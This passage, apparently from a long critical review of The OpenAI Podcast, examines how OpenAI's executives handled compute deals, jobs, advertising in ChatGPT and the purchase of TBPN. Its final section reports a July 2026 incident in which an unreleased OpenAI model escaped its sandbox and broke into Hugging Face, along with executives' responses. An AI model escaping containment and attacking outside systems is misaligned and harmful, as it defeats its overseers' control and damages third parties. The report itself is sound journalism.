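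He also didn't ask what the systems would cost or how OpenAI would pay for them. Those were the obvious questions in the autumn of 2025, after a run of deals that, according to Stratechery, included Nvidia, AMD, Samsung and Oracle. Broadcom's shares rose more than 9% on the day of the announcement. The episode was made to launch the deal and had both parties as guests, so it was unlikely to examine whether the deal was a good one.

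Friar came closer to an answer in January 2026. In the OpenAI Podcast's *State of the AI Industry* (2026), she gives OpenAI's compute and annualized revenue at the end of three successive years.

| End of year | Compute | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 200 megawatts | $2 billion |
| 2024 | 600 megawatts | $6 billion |
| 2025 | about 2 gigawatts | a little over $20 billion |

Each gigawatt thus corresponded to about $10 billion in annual revenue. Friar concluded that more compute brings more revenue. The figures suggest that customers were still buying what OpenAI added, but they would look much the same if growing revenue were paying for the compute. If the ratio holds, the Broadcom systems alone would correspond to $100 billion a year, and 30 gigawatts to $300 billion. Friar admitted that she had to order capacity for 2028 to 2030 before she knew what the demand would be.

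Vinod Khosla, the investor who joined her in Episode 12, dismissed talk of a bubble. He said people should ignore share prices and judge demand by the number of API calls (requests that other companies' software sends to AI models). He pointed out that internet traffic showed no bubble during the dot-com crash. But investors lost fortunes while traffic kept growing, so even if usage proves that a technology is valuable, it doesn't prove that the companies building it will earn back what they spent.

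OpenAI has already dropped one of the uses that the guests gave for all this compute. Altman mentioned Sora, OpenAI's video generator, twice in Episode 8, and Friar described it as a new platform in Episode 12. In 2026 Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* reported that the company had abandoned video generation to concentrate on coding, chat and agents. OpenAI may have had better uses for the compute, so the decision doesn't show that demand for it was weak.

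Altman has since given an interview to Colossus, which introduced it as covering OpenAI's "new Jalapeno chip" without mentioning Broadcom. A named chip is still far short of the promised 10 gigawatts of working systems. The first installations are due at the end of 2026, only weeks away, but nobody will be able to judge the full promise until about 2029.

### Jobs and the demand for work

OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, and its chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, made the podcast's most ambitious economic argument in Episode 3, released on 15 July 2025. Lightcap's job is to get customers to use OpenAI's products, and Chatterji studies what happens when they do. Chatterji described this as "almost a handoff from what Brad is leading on the product side". A listener posted the whole conversation on the forum LessWrong under the title *Transcript*.

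Lightcap said OpenAI sees in its own data that when it cuts the price of a model, use rises by more than the price fell. He wondered whether the same would happen elsewhere, for example whether people would want a thousand times as much legal advice if it became a hundred times cheaper. Chatterji added that new customers would become better ones. Someone who could never afford advice on buying a property might buy one with AI's help, then a second, and eventually need a human professional for the harder questions.

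The argument depends on whether demand grows faster than productivity. Suppose AI lets each lawyer handle a hundred times as many cases. If demand rises a thousandfold, there is work for ten times as many lawyers. If it rises only fiftyfold, half of them lose their jobs. OpenAI's experience with price cuts shows that people want much more AI when it gets cheaper, but not that they want much more legal work or that a human lawyer will still work on each new case.

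In Lightcap's own historical example, however, higher productivity reduced employment. He said that agriculture employed 40% of the American workforce in 1900 and employs 2% now, while producing several times as much food. People can eat only so much, so farms needed fewer workers. As he said, other work appeared that nobody in 1900 could have imagined. That is a good reason to expect jobs to exist in the long run, but it offers little comfort to people whose occupation is shrinking.

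The case that AI could help small firms was stronger. Chatterji said many countries have a "missing middle", with many tiny businesses and a few large ones, because owners can't get the advice they need to grow. An AI agent could suggest changing a menu or hiring a salesperson. He also said that agricultural advisers in Africa teach farmers about seeds and fertilizer, but for every farmer they help, perhaps ten get no help. AI would mostly advise people who otherwise get no advice, so the risk to existing jobs is small. The guests presented this as an opportunity and gave no trial results.

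Mayne then asked whether OpenAI would employ more people after AGI than before it, as Altman had predicted in the first episode. Lightcap agreed that it would, but in the same answer he said that a company that once needed 100,000 people might eventually need 50,000, then 5,000, then 100. Both could be true, because a growing company can hire while its industry employs fewer people. OpenAI's hiring is a poor guide to hiring at other companies, because OpenAI sells the technology.

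Friar and Khosla gave more concrete examples six months later, and they fit the pessimistic case at least as well. Friar's finance staff used to read every new contract for unusual terms, and before AI she would have had to hire more people as the contracts multiplied. Now an agent reads them overnight, and "I probably can have a smaller team", she said. She thought the remaining work was more interesting, and she described a consulting firm that was hiring again for jobs dealing with clients. Khosla praised a company with $150 million in annual revenue and one person in accounting, and another that had replaced ten junior salespeople with one salesperson and an AI system.

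The jobs in these stories are mostly junior ones, where researchers have also found the clearest signs of harm. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of American payroll records. It found that since late 2022 employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

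Studies of the whole labor market have found much less. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale University found no discernible disruption in the mix of American occupations since ChatGPT launched. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who linked surveys of Danish workers to official records, found almost no effect on pay or hours. Economists at Anthropic reported in March 2026 that unemployment had not risen systematically among exposed workers, though companies seemed to be hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. This is consistent with the Stanford result, because companies can stop hiring graduates without dismissing anyone. None of these studies shows the surge in demand for human work that Lightcap hoped for. They also cover the effects of models weaker than those of late 2026.

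In Episode 3 Chatterji promised to help with this problem. He wanted to find out which industries and places AI would affect first, and he recalled the lasting damage to manufacturing towns in the upper Midwest. He said his team was doing rigorous research to inform the public about what was coming.

In December 2025 WIRED reported that some people close to that work no longer believed it was happening. Its sources said OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. Tom Cunningham, an economist on the team, had left in September, writing in a parting message to colleagues of a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for the company. OpenAI replied that the team rigorously studies both benefits and disruptions, and that its scope had grown since Chatterji arrived. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should build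 solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, because it was the company putting AI into the world.

Most of WIRED's sources were anonymous, and Cunningham's message doesn't show that OpenAI falsified anything. But a company can mislead people with accurate studies if it publishes only the favorable ones, and outsiders would struggle to notice. Kwon partly conceded the point in his reply, since researchers expected to support a product have a reason to find that it works. OpenAI later said that a public talk by Chatterji, which covered its certificates and jobs platform, presented the company "as both a researcher and a solution-builder".

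### Advertising in ChatGPT

Altman called advertising a last resort in 2024. In the podcast's first episode, in June 2025, he was no longer against it in principle, but said OpenAI must never change an answer because someone had paid. He thought ads outside the answer might be acceptable if users found them useful and could see that they didn't influence the answer, and that the burden of proof should be high.

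OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test ads. Episode 12 came out three days later, but Friar spoke in it as if the company were only "beginning to think about" them. She said 95% of users paid nothing and that OpenAI's mission included people who couldn't pay. She promised that ChatGPT would always give users its best answer, "not the paid for answer", and that there would always be a version without ads. She thought someone planning a weekend in San Diego might welcome an ad from Airbnb and even want to talk to it.

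The tests began on 9 February 2026, and the same day OpenAI released Episode 13, whose only guest was Asad Awan, one of the leaders of the advertising work. In the transcript of *The Thinking Behind Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), he explains the separation that Altman had asked for. The model receives no information about whether an ad will appear when it writes its answer, and a separate system places any ad below the answer in a labeled banner. If a user asks about the banner, ChatGPT replies that it can't see one, unless the user has pressed a button that passes the ad to the model. OpenAI matches ads to conversations itself and doesn't show the conversations to advertisers. Another system is supposed to detect sensitive subjects, such as health and politics, and keep ads away from them. Awan said he had never seen such high precision in any product, but he gave no error rate.

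He also listed the priorities OpenAI uses to settle internal disputes, in order: users' trust, value to users, value to advertisers, and revenue. His example was an ad so well chosen that the user buys the product, then wonders whether the app has been listening through the microphone. OpenAI would reject such an ad because, although it was useful, it reduced the user's trust.

Mayne said that in ten years, when a whole division is responsible for advertising revenue, someone might ask, "do we need the wall between the model and the ads?" Awan answered that OpenAI is "in the business of trust". He said people won't give their most important information to an assistant they doubt, so "you can't drift when the incentive is set up to be the best".

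This is a reasonable argument against crude abuses. If ChatGPT began to recommend blenders from whichever manufacturer paid most, people would notice and some would leave. But the incentive discourages only what users can detect. A model that became slightly more likely to discuss shopping might bring in a good deal of money without losing users' trust.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years at OpenAI, resigned on the day the tests began and explained her reasons in The New York Times that week. She didn't think advertising was wrong in itself, and she expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles. But she worried that the revenue would give the company strong reasons to override those principles later, as she believed had happened at Facebook. She also pointed out that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought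 it had no other agenda.

Others had the same worry about gradual change. The AI Daily Brief (2026) quoted a warning that companies introduce ads as a separate feature, wait for people to get used to them and then "slowly integrate ads deeper into the core experience". In Retail Media Breakfast Club's *OpenAI Ads Inside ChatGPT*, a commentary on Awan's interview, the host found the wall better than expected but asked whether it would survive the pressure for revenue in the third year. AdExchanger's *The Chatbot Ad Platform* attributed that pressure to AI companies spending billions on training and running models while their revenue lagged behind.

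Anthropic made fun of the plan in Super Bowl commercials the day before Episode 13. When Mayne raised the competitors' jokes, Awan said that companies have different missions and that reserving the best AI for people who can pay would be elitist. He has a point, because a free service with ads is worth more to most people than one that stops after five questions. But ads also appear on Go, OpenAI's cheapest subscription, so some paying users see them too.

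The basic rules have not changed so far. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a guide for advertisers, excludes Plus, Pro and business subscribers from ads, along with accounts that OpenAI identifies as belonging to under-18s. The system chooses ads based on the current conversation and, if the user has personalization on, selected information about their wider use of ChatGPT. Awan said users could clear that information or keep past chats out of it.

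OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced on 31 August that ads, launched less than 200 days earlier, were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year from tens of thousands of advertisers. That is only about a twentieth of the total annual revenue rate Friar gave for the end of 2025. OpenAI can still afford to protect the wall, so the wall's survival so far is weak evidence of what will happen when ads bring in a larger share of revenue.

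Awan's plans may also make the wall between ads and answers harder to define. He imagined ChatGPT learning that a user likes ramen and searching in the background for a vegan version the user had never heard of, while sellers used a marketplace to reach similar people. A banner is easy to separate from an answer, but when an agent chooses the product, its recommendation is the answer, and OpenAI would have to show that the sellers' money didn't influence the choice.

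## How outsiders treated the podcast

Journalists have written far more about what OpenAI's executives said on the podcast than about the podcast itself.

### Altman's remarks in the news

The conversation about parenthood took up just over three of the first episode's forty minutes, according to the chapter times in MyPodcastData, but it produced much of the early coverage. TechCrunch reported Altman's remarks about looking after his baby, as did Fortune and others. PC Gamer's *OpenAI supremo Sam Altman says he 'doesn't know how'*, which credited TechCrunch, turned the remarks into a joke about a man who couldn't manage a newborn without a chatbot.

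PC Gamer did include Altman's acknowledgement that people had long raised babies without ChatGPT, which makes the remark less silly. It also reasonably objected to his claim that children will grow up "vastly more capable", arguing that someone who has always let AI do the writing may never learn to write well. But it left out his warning that "this is not all going to be good". It also complained that he didn't balance his "one-sided narrative" by mentioning problems such as hallucination, although he had said in the same episode that people trust ChatGPT too much, given that it hallucinates. The article included the video and told readers to decide for themselves, but those who didn't watch it would have got the wrong idea of what he said.

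In late June and early July 2025, other news sites, several of them in India, presented Altman's remark about trust as a public warning from the head of the company. They quoted him accurately, and the warning was worth repeating, but readers were less likely to learn that he was answering a question about advertising. Without that context, he seemed more critical of his own product than he was.

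TechRadar quoted Altman at greater length and criticized the exchange itself. Its writer objected mainly to what followed the softball question. Altman predicted that some people would form unhealthy attachments to chatbots, then said that society is "good at figuring out how to mitigate the downsides". The writer thought this sounded like "washing his hands of a problem that OpenAI is creating". The article also raised the age limit, which would have made a good follow-up question. It pointed out that OpenAI's guidelines say ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13, and that few older children want to talk about Thomas the Tank Engine.

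TechRadar joked that Altman's PR advisers must have taken the day off. But OpenAI produced the episode and could have cut the exchange, so either nobody there saw a problem with it or someone decided to leave it in.

Hardly anyone has written about the podcast as corporate messaging, probably because most people expect a company's own podcast to favor the company. PC Gamer's accusation of "AI evangelism" was aimed at Altman rather than the show, and trade commentary on Episode 13 was mostly about the ads. The argument about OpenAI and the media started in April 2026, over a different show.

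### The purchase of TBPN

OpenAI (2026) announced on 2 April that it had bought TBPN, the Technology Business Programming Network, a three-hour live talk show about the technology industry that airs every weekday. Jordi Hays and John Coogan, both former entrepreneurs, started it in October 2024. Its audience was small, at about 70,000, but included many founders and investors. OpenAI didn't disclose the price. The Financial Times put it in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, and *Why Top Tech Titans Talk to TBPN* (Frankel, 2026) gave a reported figure of $100 million to $125 million.

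Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff that TBPN would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions. She also said the show would report to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and that she wanted the hosts to help with communications and marketing outside the show.

The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage* argued that these promises contradict each other, because OpenAI pays the salaries and can replace the staff, so the hosts have only as much freedom as it gives them. Martin Peers of The Information thought the promise of independence was "irrelevant" for a different reason. Gold and Stelter's *OpenAI isn’t just buying a podcast — it’s buying influence* quotes him asking whether anyone could imagine TBPN doing a hard-hitting piece on OpenAI. He didn't hold this against the show, since he saw a place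 for "techies to talk with other techies". In his own column there, he described TBPN's specialty as "schmoozy interviews with tech CEOs" and suggested that the purchase might make more sense than it seemed.

The Decoder worried about what OpenAI could make the hosts do, while Peers doubted that OpenAI would need to make them do anything. Coogan's account supports Peers. In Newcomer Pod's *John Coogan on Selling TBPN to OpenAI* (2026), he said that he and Hays had loved the idea of ads in ChatGPT when almost nobody else did, so they had asked OpenAI's people "Can you hit the numbers?" rather than what was wrong with the idea. OpenAI bought a show that already agreed with it about an important part of its business, and a promise of independence doesn't change that.

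Other critics thought OpenAI was buying influence over a small but important group. Margaret O'Mara, a historian of technology, told Michigan Public (2026) that the company was "trying to control the conversation within the industry". Defector's *Tech Media Propaganda Operation Makes It Official, Goes In House At OpenAI* was harsher and argued that AI companies have little respect for journalism because their products are meant to replace it.

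Lehane replied, in Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026), that the agreement includes the commitment to independence, and that the show would be more effective the more people recognized it as independent. The second argument has the same weakness as Asad Awan's defense of the ads in ChatGPT, since it gives OpenAI a reason to avoid only interference that viewers would notice. Lehane also told CNN that the deal resembled news outlets running sponsored content and sports teams having their own channels. Those were poor examples, because people don't generally think of either as independent.

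Hunt (2026), an executive at HubSpot, a software company that has bought several newsletters and podcasts, made a better case for company-owned media in Fortune. He argued that audiences don't care who owns a show as long as people they trust keep giving them something worth their time. An owner that turned the show into advertising would destroy what it had paid for. Hunt knows the business, though he has an interest in defending it. But an audience can be happy with a show that never reports anything damaging about its owner, so keeping the audience doesn't prove the show is independent. Hunt himself expected the winning companies to "control how those products are understood", which is close to what O'Mara was worried about.

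The history is also inconclusive. The electronics company RCA created NBC in 1926, partly to sell radios, but NBC became a serious news organization.

TBPN was still broadcasting daily in June 2026. OpenAI had planned to close the show's advertising business, but Coogan said in a late July interview that about ten advertisers had returned after watching to see whether the hosts could still speak freely. He said that OpenAI "can't tell us anything" and that the show was still profitable. Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* had questioned whether OpenAI's competitors would still appear and suggested that the show might come to rely on the company's partners and investors. The day before his interview, Coogan had talked to Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, which supplies chips to OpenAI. Her appearance fits that prediction, though any technology show would want her as a guest.

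OpenAI has never promised that The OpenAI Podcast is independent, and the company's name is in the title, so Lehane's comparison with a sports team's channel fits it much better than it fits TBPN. But OpenAI calls the conversations "honest", and listeners can check that against what Mayne asks and what the show leaves out.

### Mayne's questions and other people's

On 24 June 2025, six days after the first episode, Altman and Brad Lightcap appeared at a live recording of Hard Fork, a New York Times podcast about technology. Altman repeated his complaint about the newspaper's lawsuit and users' privacy. The hosts asked about people whose conversations with ChatGPT had led them into conspiracy theories or worse. Altman said that OpenAI tried to cut such conversations short or suggest professional help, but hadn't worked out how to get a warning through to someone in a fragile state. He had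 told Mayne that society would have to solve a similar problem.

The Hard Fork hosts also raised a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. Lightcap said that OpenAI had seen no evidence of this. Three weeks later, in Episode 3, he had much more time to explain why he expected demand for work to grow. The weakness of his position was clearer from the farming example he gave there than from his earlier short denial.

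Mayne was weakest on money. In October 2025 Ben Thompson began his Stratechery interview by asking Altman for the "grand unifying theory" behind OpenAI's many deals and announcements. Mayne asked nothing like that about the Broadcom deal. But he handled advertising better than TBPN had while it was still independent, because he asked whether ads and answers would stay separate.

Greg Brockman's story about OpenAI's models improving its new chip served as a small advertisement for the models in Episode 8 of Mayne's show. He told Thompson a fuller version in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026. With a month left before a deadline, the team knew that the model's changes were correct but didn't understand all of them. It decided to spend the month getting more changes instead of studying the ones it had. Thompson asked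 whether people defending computers against attack would also have to trust AI that completely. Brockman said they could use work they hadn't fully inspected if they had enough other checks, but that humans must remain accountable for the result.

Thompson asked follow-up questions more often than Mayne did, but he wasn't hostile. He spent the first part of the interview on Brockman's childhood in North Dakota and ended by congratulating him on OpenAI's new model, Astra.

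The podcast's main advantage is its access to people who rarely give long interviews. Altman and Brockman can talk to almost any journalist, but few outlets would give 37 minutes to Mark Handley and Greg Steinbrecher, who work on OpenAI's computer networks. In Episode 18 they discussed why training a large model puts unusual strain on a network. Thousands of processors have to work in lockstep, so one failed connection can hold up all of them. With five other companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, OpenAI developed a system called Multipath Reliable Connection that routes data around such failures, and made it available to the rest of the industry. The episode serves OpenAI's interests by making the company look competent and generous, but an engineer could still learn something from it.

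OpenAI's episode notes show that the podcast also discusses some doubts. Episode 12 spent more than nine minutes on how the AI boom differs from the dot-com bubble, and Episode 13 spent almost three of its 25 minutes on skepticism about ads. Episode 15 compared the Model Spec with Anthropic's equivalent document, and Episode 10 covered what AI still couldn't do for scientists. OpenAI's guests answered these doubts, so nobody was there to challenge their answers.

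Several guests also admitted things that embarrassed OpenAI, including Mark Chen on sycophancy, Jason Wolfe on the confidentiality rule and Sébastien Bubeck on the Erdős problems. A pure advertisement would have left these out, but in each case OpenAI had already fixed the problem or had something better to report. In the summer of 2026, the company had a more serious failure that it was still dealing with.

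### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from outside systems, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. It was the best known of the incidents involving its own agents that OpenAI disclosed that year. Brockman answered journalists' questions about it within days. Forlini (2026), who covered the meeting for Fortune, reported that he called the attack "indicative of the times we are in" and suggested that models were becoming too capable for companies to measure everything they could do.

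Thompson asked him about it again in September. Brockman said OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems and was using Astra to look for weaknesses. "Why didn't you do this before?" Thompson asked. Brockman replied that there had been a sandbox, and Thompson said nobody could have tested it properly. When Brockman mentioned a February program that gave trusted defenders access to OpenAI's models, Thompson asked why the company hadn't used those models to check its own sandbox. Brockman argued that earlier models would have made much less progress, but conceded that "there's time that defenders lost".

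He later added that OpenAI had built a much more secure sandbox early in 2026. Outside interviewers miss things too, as Thompson did when he didn't ask why the model that attacked Hugging Face wasn't in that sandbox, or how it got out if it was.

Altman also faced questions about the company's troubles. Heath (2026) interviewed OpenAI's leaders in August for TIME's *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot*, and ThePrint quotes Altman's admission there that "We clearly had some missteps as a company", on products and research. In Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*, released on 1 September, he explained why OpenAI had slowed some of its most advanced research and delayed a major training run after the attack. Two weeks later, Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported his view that safety, not business pressure, must decide how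 fast the company moves.

Even a friendly interviewer, John Collison, raised the subject when he talked to Altman over a beer on Cheeky Pint in October. Collison, whose company Stripe once employed Brockman, asked whether it had been a mistake to make models better at hacking through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task. Altman conceded that people could fairly ask "who asked for this?" He then criticized his industry for failing to explain why the benefits of AI were worth its dangers, which did not address whether the training was a mistake. The two men spent about seven minutes on sandboxing.

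Through Episode 22, none of The OpenAI Podcast's episode notes or chapter titles mentioned the Hugging Face incident or any other involving OpenAI's agents. A guest may have mentioned one in passing, but no episode was about them. This may be partly because OpenAI released only one episode between July and mid-November, Episode 22, which was about motor racing.

That is a weak excuse, because the podcast can move quickly when OpenAI has something to announce. It released episodes on the same days as GPT-5-Codex, the Broadcom deal and the first tests of ads in ChatGPT. The company was also willing to discuss the attack. Brockman wrote on his personal blog that it "showed that we underestimated" what OpenAI's models could do in real cyberattacks. Most other coverage overlooked this admission, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*.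 The newsletter thezvi quotes Jakub Pachocki saying that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run "remains on hold" while the company tests its safeguards, and Jason Wolfe saying he was glad it was taking such steps. All three had been guests on the podcast, and Mayne could have asked any of them back.
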